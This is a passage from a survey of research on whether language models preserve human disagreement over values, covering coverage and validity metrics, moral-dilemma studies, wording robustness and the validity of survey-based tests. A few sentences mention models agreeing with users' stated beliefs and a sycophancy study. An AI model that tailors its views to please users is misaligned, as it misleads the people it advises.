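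Seven models are too few to establish a relation between coverage and neutrality. If the two were unrelated, a correlation at least this strong would still appear more than a third of the time. But a model can score high on neutrality and low on coverage, because a generic centrist answer favours neither party and may represent hardly anyone, as the answer about carbon emissions did. A developer who trains a model to seem neutral could therefore increase averaging out without noticing.

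### Why coverage needs a check on validity

Adding more positions to an answer never lowers its coverage, even if nobody holds them. Wu and Bodhwani therefore pair coverage with validity:

coverage = supported positions in the answer / all supported positions

validity = supported positions in the answer / all positions in the answer

Suppose the camera city's residents hold five distinct positions. An answer that gives three of them has 60% coverage and 100% validity. An answer that lists twelve positions, the five real ones and seven that no resident holds, has 100% coverage but only 42% validity. A reader of the longer answer can't tell which seven are invented. Wu and Bodhwani also recommend merging paraphrases before counting, because an answer that states one position in four ways can appear to contain four positions.

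OvertonBench does not measure validity. Participants could give a low rating to an answer that buried their view in a long list, but the score does not penalise invented positions. Poole-Dayan and colleagues leave the effects of length and hedging to future work.

The gap matters more once developers train for coverage. In *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*, Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) rewarded small models for each reference position their answers matched. Each position in an answer could match only one reference position, and a separate reward encouraged positions that differed from each other. Qwen2.5 3B rose from 16.6 to 46.7 out of 100 on an automatic test of how well answers covered the reference positions. Without this training, the model scored 27.2 when explicitly asked for several perspectives.

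Ordinary training methods can therefore raise coverage a good deal. But the reward from Fu and colleagues penalises repetition without penalising distinct positions that nobody holds. The reference positions also started as machine-generated text that people later reviewed. A high score shows that a model can produce a broad list, but comparing that list with positions that people volunteered would be a stricter test.

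### Coverage of what people wrote on Reddit

In *Evaluating Language Model Pluralism through In-the-wild Crowd Discussions*, Mundada, Surana and colleagues (2026) draw positions from real discussions and measure both coverage and validity. The WildSCOPE dataset contains about 1,200 Reddit threads on economics, politics and personal conflicts. The PLURALEVAL method splits each comment into single claims, groups claims that make the same point, and summarises each group. A language model then judges which summaries an answer expresses.

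Coverage fell when the prompt revealed what the user believed, because the models left out opposing views. A stated belief also affected the models' judgment of what other people think. In one check on threads about personal conflicts, GPT-4.1 picked the more popular of two opinions 77.4% of the time, but only 71.2% after the user stated a belief.

The language model that does the matching is lenient. Mundada and colleagues compared its decisions with those of two people on 100 pairs and found that it agreed with them 80% of the time, versus about 50% for guessing. Most of its errors were matches between opinions on the same topic that differed in substance. The researchers argue that this leniency affects every model, so comparisons between models are still valid. But a vague answer is related to nearly every opinion on its topic, so it may benefit more from lenient matching than a precise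 one. For example, "Cameras should respect people's privacy" could count as a match for "there should be no cameras".

One peer reviewer wrote that the main experiment counts the positions found across several answers to the same question, although a user normally sees only one answer. A model that argues for cameras in one answer and against them in the next would get credit for both views. Another reviewer asked for evidence that people see high-scoring answers as more pluralistic. Mundada and colleagues replied that raters would need to know every position in the discussion to judge this. OvertonBench avoids this difficulty by asking people only about their own view.

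A related study, *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026), compared model-written book reviews with human ones, and its results depended heavily on the size of the unit measured. When prompted with varied personas, Gemini 2.5 covered 98% of the human reviewers' topics, but all the models covered considerably fewer of the reviewers' perspectives, meaning the ways topics combine within a review. The same could happen with value tradeoffs. Nearly every answer about cameras will mention both security and privacy, but people's positions are particular ways of weighing the two.

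### Several views in one longer answer

Lake and colleagues offer the best reply to the charge that training averages out disagreement. They argue that much of the variety lost between answers reappears within one longer answer. They counted "yes", "no" and "both" answers, and also tested directly whether training had removed useful content.

Lake and colleagues put 50 open-ended questions, such as requests for advice, to the base and chat versions of Llama 2, drawing five base answers for each chat answer. GPT-4 rated how helpful each base answer was and how much of its content appeared in the chat answer. The chat answers usually contained the information in helpful base answers, and the content they left out came mostly from unhelpful ones. The researchers conclude that filtering out bad answers and combining good ones largely explain the apparent loss of diversity.

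This is a good argument against treating repetitive wording as proof of averaging out. Five nearly identical answers that each explain four views can contain more ideas than five different answers that each explain only one. However, the test would miss several kinds of loss.

The comparison can miss rare views. If the base version expresses a view in 10% of its answers, a sample of five answers has a 59% chance of missing it. The comparison also can't detect a view that people hold but the base version never expresses. GPT-4, the judge, may rate a blunt, one-sided answer as unhelpful because it is one-sided. If a view appears only in such answers, the comparison would then treat its loss as minor.

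The test also measures what information an answer contains, not how the answer weighs it. Suppose a base answer says that cameras aren't worth it, however much crime they prevent, because people should be able to walk around unobserved. A chat answer that lists privacy as one of several concerns covers most of this information but omits the judgment that privacy outweighs security, which makes the base answer a position on the tradeoff.

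OvertonBench compares model answers with people's viewpoints, which Lake and colleagues did not do. Single answers from much newer assistants represented only about 39% of the viewpoints that people held, which limits Lake and colleagues' reply. But this result doesn't refute their claim about training, because Poole-Dayan and colleagues tested no base models, and coverage may have been just as low before the assistants' training. To find out, a tester could ask the same participants to rate one answer from a chat model and a set of answers from its base version.

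Even full coverage would not restore the shares, as with the camera model that always sets out both positions.

### Verdicts and reasons on real dilemmas

*The Pluralistic Moral Gap* (Russo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) compares people's verdicts and reasons with those of language models. The dilemmas come from a Reddit forum where people describe a personal conflict, such as refusing to pay for a brother's degree, and ask whether they were in the wrong. Because models have trained on this forum and might have memorised the replies, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite each post and kept only the rewrites that it no longer identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas and 51,776 human judgments, about 32 per dilemma. Each judgment contains a verdict, "acceptable" or "unacceptable", and a written reason.

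Ten models then judged each dilemma as many times as people had. The researchers took the difference between the share of people who said "acceptable" and the share of model answers that did. With two options, this is the total variation distance (TV). The distance averaged 0.25 for the best GPT models, 0.28 for the Claude models, and 0.22 for a panel of answers drawn from all ten models. Telling models to answer as people of various ages and genders did not improve on the best GPT models.

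The match was close where nearly everyone agreed and poor where people split. In the most evenly divided dilemmas, the average difference was about 0.34 for GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. Random variation accounts for part of this, since two samples of 32 from an even split would differ by about 0.10 on average. The rest is consistent with Russo and colleagues' observation that the answers often settled on a single verdict, usually "acceptable".

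This pattern could arise even if models understand divisive cases as well as other cases. A model that always gave the majority's verdict would differ from people by 0.05 where 95% of them agree and by 0.45 where 55% agree. Any model whose verdicts stay nearly unanimous will therefore differ more from people as they divide, even if it can predict the split exactly. When people split evenly, a difference of 0.34 means the model gives one verdict 84% of the time. Another possible cause is that people judged the original posts and the models judged the rewritten ones, which may lack details that swayed some readers.

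To compare the reasons, Russo and colleagues used a language model to extract the values that each one mentioned, then sorted the 3,783 resulting expressions into 60 values. People and models shared nine of their ten most common values, but the models relied on them far more:

| | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Share of mentions that refer to autonomy | 5.5% | 22.3% |
| Share of mentions that refer to the ten most common values | 35.2% | 81.6% |
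| Average spread of values within one dilemma (normalised entropy) | 0.57 | 0.46 |

The difference was smaller within a single dilemma than across the whole collection, but it was larger in the dilemmas that divided people most. In those dilemmas, a person seeking advice might also gain most from considerations they had overlooked.

As with the physicians, the comparison is between a crowd and one model, and a single commenter might also return to the same few values. Counting mentions also reveals little about how much weight each value gets. Two people can both mention a woman's autonomy and reach opposite verdicts on whether she may skip a family wedding, because one of them thinks her sister's feelings matter more.

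The researchers' remedy, Dynamic Moral Profiling, adds a set of values to the prompt. The method draws the set at random, so each answer can receive a different one. For a dilemma about family, it is more likely to draw values that people often mention in family dilemmas. The method improved the match with human judgments by 64.3% and the diversity of values by 13.1%. If the 13.1% applies to the average spread within a dilemma, the models' spread would rise from 0.46 to about 0.52, still below the human 0.57.

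The variety comes from human answers that the researchers collected beforehand, as it did in the studies where a prompt stated the target shares. The improvement therefore doesn't show that models would produce this variety unprompted. A person who asks once would also get advice that depends partly on which values the method happened to draw.

### Values in real conversations

Researchers chose the questions in all these tests, but *Values in the Wild* (2025), a study from Anthropic, analyses the values that appear in real conversations between people and a language model. Such transcripts can show better than any short questionnaire whether a model appeals to different values in different situations. For example, a model might stress honesty when helping someone write a job reference and kindness when helping with a funeral speech.

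That kind of variation may look like the opposite of averaging out, but transcripts alone can't establish this. Suppose a model sides with privacy in 90% of conversations about reading a teenager's diary and in 20% of conversations about theft from a shop. Whether it has preserved people's disagreement depends on figures that the transcripts don't contain:

| Share that sides with privacy | Diary | Shop theft |
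|---|---|---|
| Model, in the transcripts | 90% | 20% |
| People, if they respond to the situation as the model does | 90% | 20% |
| People, if they are more divided | 60% | 45% |

If the second row is true, the model's shares match people's in both cases. If the third row is true, the model's answers hide much of the disagreement about each case and exaggerate how different people think the two cases are. The same transcripts fit both rows. A fixed weighting could also produce them, because more privacy may be at stake in a diary than in a shop.

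Some of the variation in real conversations may also come from models agreeing with their users, since someone who asks about reading a diary often reveals whether they want to. People who ask a chatbot for advice are not a random sample of the population, so even a perfect match with their views would leave out the views of everyone who didn't ask.

A fair comparison would start with a sample of real requests, with identifying details removed. Recruited participants would say what they would advise in each case, then rate the model's actual reply, as in OvertonBench. Russo and colleagues come closest, because they used dilemmas that people wrote about their own lives and that other people answered. But their models replied to a single rewritten post, without the follow-up messages in which a user might push for the answer they want.

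## Asking the same question in other forms

The results of every test so far may depend on how its questions are worded. If a model supports street cameras when asked for its "opinion" but opposes them when asked for its "view", a tester who tries only one wording will report a preference that the other contradicts. Asking a model the same question in several forms tests whether its preference holds across wordings, and also shows how far to trust the results of the other tests.

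### Changes of form and changes of substance

New option letters, a typing error, a friendlier tone, a paraphrase or a translation change only the form of a question. They don't affect how the cameras would help or harm anyone, so a model's answer should stay the same. The answer may rightly change when the stakes or the people affected change, for example if the cameras are moved from a railway station to an addiction clinic, or if the footage is kept for a year instead of a week.

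| | Same answer when the stakes change | Different answer when the stakes change |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer when the form changes | Possible averaging out: one answer for every case | A response to the case |
| Different answer when the form changes | Noise | A response to the case mixed with noise |

Getting the same answer to every version of a question is only a warning sign, because the tester may not have changed the stakes enough to alter the answer. A model with a fixed weighting can also give different answers, as did the one that accepted cameras at the station and refused them at the clinic.

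To separate a response to the case from noise, a tester has to vary both the value-related details and the wording of the same questions. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* comes close to this design. In its tests, 23% of answers changed with a case's value-related details, and 3% changed when the question was simply repeated. Paraphrasing changed fewer than 9% of answers on average in three leading models, even when the rewording was heavy. Most of the 23% therefore seems to be a response to the values at stake.

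### Two studies from 2024 that seemed to disagree

*Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) studied the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with 62 statements such as "all authority should be questioned". Respondents answer each on a four-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", with no neutral option. The test then places them on an economic scale from left to right and a social scale from libertarian to authoritarian. Twelve earlier studies had given the test to language models, and ten of them used prompts meant to force a choice.

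When they weren't forced to choose, the models often didn't. The most compliant of ten models picked an option for 75.8% of the statements, and five models never or almost never did. Of 100 replies that made no choice, 63 argued for both sides and only 6 were refusals. Forcing a choice hides the two-sided answers these models would otherwise give.

The researchers then reworded the question in ten ways for the two models that complied most, GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B. They used a temperature of 0, so random sampling can't explain the differences. GPT-3.5 scored −1.5 on the economic scale and −1.9 on the social scale when asked how it "perceives" the statements, but −3.2 and −4.4 when told to "state" its opinion. This shift is larger than the distance between Joe Biden and Donald Trump on the test's chart. GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers to 23 of the 62 statements and Mistral to 14, but both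 models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart under every wording.

Changing the format had a more consistent effect. When asked for a blog post or a similar text that took a clear stance, GPT-3.5 went from mostly agreeing to mostly disagreeing on 19 statements, and Mistral on 23. Neither model went from disagreeing to agreeing on any statement. Random noise would have produced changes in both directions, so the format seems to push the answers one way, perhaps because the models tend to agree with statements in a questionnaire. Averaging over many wordings of the questionnaire would not remove this bias.

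Moore, Deshpande and Yang (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Consistent over Value-laden Questions?*, reached a more favourable conclusion using 8,000 questions on more than 300 topics. They compared a model's answers across paraphrases, across related questions on one topic, between multiple-choice and written answers, and across English, Chinese, German and Japanese. They measured consistency by the average Jensen–Shannon divergence between each answer distribution and a central one, which can be at most about 0.46 for questions with two options.

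Large models were at least as consistent as the 165 people who answered some of the same questions. Across related questions about one topic, the average inconsistency was 0.29 for people and 0.19 for the 70-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 3. Some inconsistency is reasonable, since a person can think euthanasia is morally wrong and still want it to be legal. Like people, the chat models were more consistent on some topics, such as women's rights, than on others, such as euthanasia.

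Moore and colleagues suggest that model size explains the difference from earlier work, because their result holds for models with at least 34 billion parameters and Mistral 7B is much smaller. The scoring probably matters too. Suppose a model's probability of saying yes is 55% under one wording and 45% under another. Röttger and colleagues would count a contradiction, because the more likely answer changes from yes to no. Moore and colleagues would record almost perfect consistency, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two distributions is only 0.007.

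Their comparison with people is uneven for the same reason. They recorded a person's "yes" as 100% and "no" as 0%, so a nearly undecided person who changed their answer received the largest possible penalty, while an equally undecided model received almost none. This may also help explain why base models, which spread their probabilities more widely, looked more consistent than most of their chat versions.

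The two studies can both be right, because a model can be about as consistent as people are on average while its position on a political chart still depends on a single verb in the prompt.

Kamal, Patwary and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent*, compared value questions directly with questions that have a correct answer. They made seven kinds of formal change and calculated

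consistency = number of times the most common answer appears / number of versions asked

Four model families had average consistency scores of 0.849 on factual questions and 0.787 on value questions. By comparison, a model that chose at random between two options would average 0.62 over ten versions. On value questions, replacing words with near synonyms gave a score of 0.933, paraphrasing the instruction gave 0.888, and changing the layout gave 0.743. Reordering the options reduced consistency far more than any rewording.

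When a question is reworded, models' concrete decisions may change less than their statements about values. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) compared five versions of each prompt and found that wording moderately affected the values models reported on a questionnaire, but their decisions in scenarios were highly stable. This favours tests built on value tradeoffs, although a model can decide consistently and still make the same decision for every user.

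### Format changes compared with differences between countries

The size of a wording effect means little without a comparison. Khan and colleagues compared format effects with the differences between countries. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 four-option questions from GlobalOpinionQA and varied the format by reversing the answer scale or asking for the option's text instead of its number. With answers rescaled to 0–1, the standard deviation between the 15 countries in the data was 0.114, and the format changes often had larger effects.

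The benchmark of 0.114 is only about a third of a step on a four-option scale, where one step is 0.333. Average opinions in these countries are fairly close because most disagreement is between people within a country. Even a modest format effect can therefore make a model appear to have moved from one country's position to another's.

In a second experiment, the models rated job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism. On a scale from −1 to 1, asking for reasons before the rating changed the results by 0.770 for letters that contrasted long-term and short-term outlooks, but by only 0.015 for letters that differed in their attitude to hierarchy. The researchers also told the models to act as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach, which had large effects for some values. They treat these roles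 as interchangeable, but a coach might reasonably look for different things in a letter than a manager does. Asking for reasons is also a substantive change, since it may lead a model to consider something it would otherwise have missed.

Khan and colleagues also tested whether a model's match with a culture on a few issues predicts its match on others. They grouped 65 countries using some of six cultural dimensions, then compared the results with the groups they got using all six. With only one or two dimensions, the agreement was near chance for both the models' answers and real people's answers. A model that matches Germans on privacy and security may not match them on honesty and kindness, because people's views on one subject are often a poor guide to their views on another.

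In their last test, steering, the researchers told models to answer as people from a given country. The average distance between a model's answers and the country's was 6.14 times the average distance between two countries. An automatically optimised prompt with examples reduced this to 1.94 times. A survey from another country was therefore, on average, a better guide to a country's opinions than any of these models. Some of the distance may come from comparing single choices with national averages, which rarely lie at the ends of a scale. The threefold difference between the two prompts also shows that a steering score depends on the prompt as well as the model.

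### Noise compared with differences between models

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, separate random sampling from wording. They asked 12 models ten questions from international values surveys. To measure sampling noise, they repeated one prompt with ten random seeds, the numbers that determine a model's random choices. To measure the effect of wording, they used 30 introductions, which combined ten descriptions such as "a typical person" with a neutral, friendly or blunt tone. Their noise-to-signal ratio for a model and a question is

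ratio = (σ_seed + σ_prompt) / σ_culture

where σ_seed and σ_prompt are the standard deviations of the model's answers across seeds and across introductions, and σ_culture is the standard deviation of the 12 models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that the noise is larger than the signal.

One question is how important God is in the respondent's life, on a scale from 1 to 10. Mistral 7B's answers had a standard deviation of 2.26 across seeds and 3.74 across introductions. The models' average answers had a standard deviation of 1.90, so the ratio is (2.26 + 3.74)/1.90 = 3.16.

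The ratio was above 1 in 49 of the 117 cases where the researchers could calculate it. Adding the two standard deviations is deliberately strict. If the two sources of noise are independent, their combined standard deviation is the square root of the sum of the squared standard deviations. Here that is √(2.26² + 3.74²) = 4.37, which lowers the ratio to 2.30. Applying this formula to all the published figures leaves about 37 cases above 1, still nearly a third.

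The "signal" here, σ_culture, is the spread between models, not between human groups. Suppose all 12 models give nearly the same answer, with a standard deviation of 0.2 between their averages, and each model's noise is 0.3. The ratio is 1.5, which is a failure, even though every model is steady and real countries might differ by several points. A high ratio shows that a single answer can't reliably distinguish one model from another. To test whether an answer can distinguish Swedish from Nigerian opinion, a tester would have to divide by the spread between countries, as Khan and colleagues did in their comparison.

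A low ratio is not evidence that a model preserves disagreement. For six of the ten questions, GPT-4o mini gave the same answer under every seed and introduction, so its ratio was 0. A model that averages out all disagreement would also get 0, the best possible ratio. Nguyen and Ahmad describe the ratio as a check on reliability, which is necessary but not sufficient for a valid measurement.

The ratio can also be low when one introduction produces an untypical answer. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 gave one answer under the first introduction and a different one under 25 of the other 29. Its ratio was still only 0.57, because the models differed widely on this question. A study that used only the first introduction would have reported an answer that Claude rarely gave.

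The researchers also placed the models on a map of countries whose axes are the World Values Survey's two main cultural dimensions. Changing only the tone of the introduction moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, about the distance between some countries on the map, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11. The blunt introductions only asked for direct, frank answers, so a researcher could easily have chosen one without expecting it to affect the results.

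A paraphrase that seems harmless can change a question's meaning. In an earlier version of the study, the question about God referred to God's "role" instead of God's importance. The highest ratio for that question was 7.31, compared with 3.16 under the original survey wording. A tester should therefore have people check that paraphrases keep their meaning. Moore and colleagues did this for their English questions and removed only three of the 657 paraphrases on controversial topics.

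### When the surrounding task changes

Some changes are hard to classify as form or substance. In *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026) gave five models the same choices while they wrote a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script, or with no writing task at all. A person might adopt a different voice in each, and that could reasonably change their answer to a question such as which country has "better vibes". But how many lives in one country equal one life in another should not depend on whether the text is an essay or a news article.

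Changing the task had a far larger effect than paraphrasing or changing the temperature. Exchange rates between outcomes shifted by a median factor of 2.47. A shift of that size could turn a rate of ten lives to one, like the one researchers calculated for GPT-4o from forced choices, into about four to one or 25 to one. The broad ranking of very different outcomes mostly stayed the same, so the finding undermines precise rates more than general priorities.

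Rankings of 15 countries also changed with the task. When every pair of tasks was compared for each model and trait, 37% of the comparisons showed a significant difference. The rate was 40% for matters of taste and 31% for life expectancy and democracy, where the task should not affect the answer. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive of the five models and Llama 3.1 8B the least, so more capable models were not more stable here.

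In this study, every model favoured countries in the Global North more strongly when asked the bare question than it did on average across the tasks. The bare question was therefore not a neutral baseline, though many tests treat it as one.

### When the case itself changes

*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tests changes to moral dilemmas that may rightly affect a decision. Each of its 302 dilemmas sets a moral rule against a reason to break it. In one, a gang is holding hostages, and the only way to save them is to kill its leader. The researchers made up to three changes to such cases: spelling out the benefits of breaking the rule, describing the victims' terror, and making the hostages "your family".

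They asked 22 models about each version 60 times, using three question formats, both orders of the two actions and ten repetitions. They averaged over these formal differences before they measured the effect of the change:

shift = share choosing to break the rule in the changed case − share in the original case

Nearly all the models moved towards breaking the rule, mostly by 5 to 15 percentage points. The researchers also gave 20 of the dilemmas to 132 people, each of whom saw only one version of a dilemma. The table compares the people's average shifts with those of two models, which answered many more dilemmas.

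| Change to the case | People | Qwen3 8B | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefits spelled out | +8.3 points | +17.5 | +5.3 |
| Suffering described vividly | +10.5 | +6.8 | +3.7 |
| Person affected is family or a friend | +12.2 | +6.1 | +4.7 |

Sauter and Schirmer conclude that personal ties had the largest effect on people's answers, while stated benefits had the largest effect on most models' answers. The order for people is uncertain because the 95% confidence intervals overlap (4 to 13 points for benefits, 5 to 19 for personal ties). Survey participants were also told to follow their first intuition, which may have increased the effect of emotion and family.

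They also checked whether the changes shifted each model's answers most on the same dilemmas where they shifted people's answers most, because a model could agree with people about the original cases and still respond differently to the changes. With only 20 dilemmas, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.45 to be clearly distinguishable from chance, and only six of the 66 correlations in the study did. So there is little evidence that the models respond to the same details as people, even where the average shift is similar.

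The study did not include a control that added irrelevant text. Spelling out benefits lengthened the average case from 36 words to 46, and any extra sentence might have changed some answers. A tester could add an equally long but irrelevant detail, such as the colour of the building where the gang is hiding, and subtract its effect.

Whether all three changes ought to matter is a moral question. Some philosophers hold that a stranger's life counts as much as a brother's. A vivid description of the hostages' terror adds no facts if the reader already knew they were afraid. If people respond to a detail, a model could learn the same response from them, but that doesn't show the response is right.

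A model can go from almost always obeying the rule to almost always breaking it when the hostages become family, without reflecting how much people disagree about both versions. In 60% of the original dilemmas, between 30% and 70% of people chose to break the rule. The Claude 4.5 and GPT models' answers were split that evenly on at most 20% of the dilemmas.

### What pooling many wordings can hide

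The usual remedy for noise is to ask each question in many forms and report the spread as well as the average. Kamal and colleagues recommend separating changes of wording from changes of presentation, and Nguyen and Ahmad want researchers to settle on their prompts in advance. Röttger and colleagues add that tests should resemble how people will use a model and researchers should limit their claims to the settings they tested.

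Averaging does locate a model's typical answer more precisely. Mistral 7B gave 18 usable answers about the importance of God across the 30 introductions. If they behave like independent draws, the standard error of their average is 3.74/√18 = 0.88, less than half the spread between models. Comparisons between models may also change less with wording than individual scores do. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (Lunardi, Della Mea and colleagues, 2025) found that paraphrasing the questions in tests of knowledge and reasoning lowered scores but left the ranking of 34 models fairly stable.

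However, pooling answers across wordings can make a model appear to preserve a value tradeoff when its answers depend only on the wording. Suppose a tester asks about street cameras in ten wordings, and a model always answers yes to six of them and no to the other four. The pooled answers are 60% yes, the same share as among the city's residents, although nothing about privacy or security explains the split. The table compares this model with two others, using total variation distance (TV) from the residents' shares.

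| Model | Yes under each wording | Pooled yes | TV after pooling | Average TV per wording |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer depends on wording | 100% for six, 0% for four | 60% | 0 | 0.48 |
| Same split every time | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Always yes | 100% | 100% | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Pooling answers across wordings makes the model that depends on wording look perfect, but when each wording is measured separately, that model is further from the residents than the model that always says yes. This risk is general because the TV of pooled answers is never larger than the average TV of the separate wordings, and is often much smaller. Similarly, pooling both orders of the options makes a model that always picks the first option appear evenly divided.

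Reporting the distance for each wording alongside the pooled distance exposes this error, but some noise remains even within a single wording. In the comparison with people, Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B were undecided about as often as people were divided. Yet they matched the human verdict (which could be "divided") in only 30% to 35% of the dilemmas. Sauter and Schirmer attribute the models' indecision to random noise.

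Questions on which people agree can reveal such noise, just as they can reveal an undecided model. Suppose nearly all residents oppose cameras in public toilets. If a model's answers vary as much on that question as they do on street cameras, the model is adding noise, even if its pooled answers on street cameras closely match the residents' views.

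## Whether survey questions measure a model's values at all

A model can give the same answer under every wording without revealing how it weighs values. Psychologists call a measurement reliable if repeating it gives the same result. A reliable test can still lack construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure what the tester says it measures. An answer about street cameras measures how a model weighs privacy against security only if a model with other priorities would answer differently. The answer should also be consistent with what the model does elsewhere, for example when a shopkeeper asks for help deciding where to point a camera.

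### What is left after shuffling the options

*Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) put 25 multiple-choice questions to 43 models. The questions came from the American Community Survey, which the US Census Bureau runs every year, and concern facts such as a person's sex, income and health insurance. The researchers read the models' token probabilities, as in OpinionQA, and compared them with the answers of about 3.2 million people.

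People split almost evenly on the question about sex, but most answer "no" when asked whether they gave birth in the past year. Each model's answers, by contrast, had a similar entropy on nearly every question. The letters in front of the options explained much of this. The researchers measured the preference for the letter A as

A-bias = share of "A" answers across all option orders − 1/k

where k is the number of options. A model that ignores letters scores 0, and one that always picks "A" from two options scores 0.5. All the models had substantial A-bias, and it was strongest in models with a few billion parameters or fewer. People who fill in written surveys tend to favour options near the top of the list, but the models favoured "A" even when it was further down.

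To remove these biases, the researchers averaged each model's answers over different orders of the options. The untuned models' answers were then close to an even split on every question. The tuned models' answers varied more from question to question but were not generally closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were nearer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

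As with pooled wordings, an even split can look like a good match for a divided population. If a model puts 90% of its probability on whichever option is labeled A, its support for cameras averages 50% across the two option orders. The total variation distance (TV) between that average and the residents' 60–40 split is only 0.1, compared with 0.3 for a model that puts 90% on yes in both orders.

The same output also seems to represent some groups better than others. The table shows the share of residents who say yes to three proposals, and how far each group is from a model that always splits evenly:

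| | Street cameras | Police may read messages | Keep footage for a year | Average TV from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Younger residents | 55% | 48% | 60% | 0.06 |
| Older residents | 85% | 20% | 90% | 0.35 |
| Younger residents with reversed opinions | 45% | 52% | 40% | 0.06 |

A tester might conclude that the model has learned the views of the young. But it would match them just as well if their majority changed sides on all three proposals. Kullback–Leibler divergence has the same property, since

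KL(group ‖ even split) = log₂ k × (1 − normalised entropy of the group's answers)

which depends only on how evenly the group divides.

Census questions ask about a life that a model doesn't have, so they are a poor test of values. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the opinion questions from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Models again seemed to represent a group better the more evenly its answers were spread. Santurkar and colleagues had found that untuned models best matched people who were moderate, Protestant or Catholic, or on lower incomes, and poorly matched widowed people and those aged 65 and over. In these surveys, the well-matched groups had the most evenly spread answers within their categories, and the poorly matched groups had the least evenly spread. The surprisingly good match between stated percentages and opinion in Mongolia had a similar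 explanation.

### Larger and newer models

Answers spread almost evenly across the options are mainly a problem with older and smaller models. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a partial exception in models above 70 billion parameters, where instruction tuning brought the answers closer to the census.

*Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), a study of how models respond to pressure from users, tested six newer models for order effects, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5 mini. The researchers asked each model each question 33 times, 12 of them with the options reversed. Listing an option first raised its share of the answers by only 2.1 percentage points on average. In 82.7% of question-model pairs, all 33 answers were the same. Models that answer this consistently are clearly responding to the content of the question, but their answers don't reflect any disagreement about it.

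Order effects have not disappeared, though. In follow-up questions, GPT-5 mini moved towards the first option by 15.8 points in one format and towards the last option by 23.3 points in another. Small models can still be very unstable. When Williams and colleagues reversed the answer scale for phi-3, its average answers moved by about a fifth of the scale. Training on survey data helps. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) reports scores between 0.78 and 0.89 for a trained Llama 3 8B, and shuffling the options lowered them by only 0.02 to 0.08.

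### Whether models share people's response biases

People's answers also depend on how a question is asked. For instance, people tend to agree with statements, and support for a ban differs when the question says "forbid" rather than "not allow". If models made the same errors for the same reasons, survey researchers could apply their usual corrections.

Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, tested this with 2,578 pairs of questions and nine models. In some pairs, the questions differed by one of five changes known to affect people's answers, such as rewording a neutral question to begin "Wouldn't you agree". In others, they differed by typing errors or scrambled letters, which don't normally change people's answers. The researchers sampled 50 answers to each question.

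No model reproduced all five human biases, and all of them reacted significantly to some spelling changes that don't affect people. Llama 2 70B was the most similar to people, but typing errors or scrambled letters still affected its answers on three of the five types of question. The versions tuned on human feedback reacted less to the wording changes that affect people and more to the spelling changes. Models that matched public opinion well were no more likely to have human-like biases.

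This suggests that models and people reach their answers differently, even when the answers agree. The evidence is incomplete, because Tjuatja and colleagues took the human effects from earlier studies rather than giving their own question pairs to people. A more recent study of World Values Survey questions, cited in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026), did find that models' sensitivity to wording mirrored human biases.

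### Scores with a baseline and a human ceiling

*Plausible but Not Valid* applies the tests psychologists use to check a questionnaire. Its human data are the answers of 263 Lithuanian employees to 68 questions about their work performance, engagement and attitudes to change. The researchers gave 37 models the profiles of 100 of these employees, including details such as age, role and years in the job, and asked each model to answer as each employee.

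The overall score runs from 0 to 1. The shares of people giving each answer make up 25% of it, and the correlations between questions make up another 25%. Reliability makes up 20%, as does a known relation in which attitudes to change affect performance through engagement. Differences between groups make up the last 10%.

| Source of the answers | Score |
|---|---|
| The same 100 people's real answers | 0.89 |
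| Gaussian copula fitted to the other 163 people | 0.82 |
| Best language model (MiniMax M3) | 0.81 |
| Average of the 37 models' answers | 0.56 |
| Each answer drawn separately from the human shares | 0.44 |
| Always the midpoint of the scale | 0.10 |

A score of 0.81 is hard to judge without a ceiling and a baseline. The real answers provide the ceiling, which sampling noise keeps below 1. The baselines show how much of the score can be reached without a language model. MiniMax M3 covers 84% of the distance from separately drawn answers to the ceiling, but none of the distance from the copula to the ceiling. Both figures are correct, but they compare the model with different baselines, so readers need to know which one a study used.

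The copula had an advantage because it was fitted to 163 people's answers to the same questions, while the models were given only a profile. A researcher with no survey data could not build it. The comparison also depends on the weighting, and the best model beat the copula by 0.80 to 0.70 when the relation through engagement and the group differences counted for more.

Averaging the models' answers produced a lower score than any single model's and removed the variation between simulated people. Individual models' answers also varied too little, though the problem was milder. The standard deviation of one respondent's answers across the questions was 1.19 points for people and 0.79 for models, which chose the middle of the scale more often and the ends less often.

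The simulated employees were nevertheless consistent. When the researchers repeated the questionnaire, 23 of 31 models matched or exceeded a published stability figure for people. But a formula fitted to simulated employees usually predicted real employees' performance poorly, and on average it did worse than guessing the mean for everyone. The models did better on group differences. Changing a persona's role from employee to manager moved the answers by 0.49 human standard deviations, close to the real difference of 0.46, whereas models have exaggerated group differences in other traits in national surveys.

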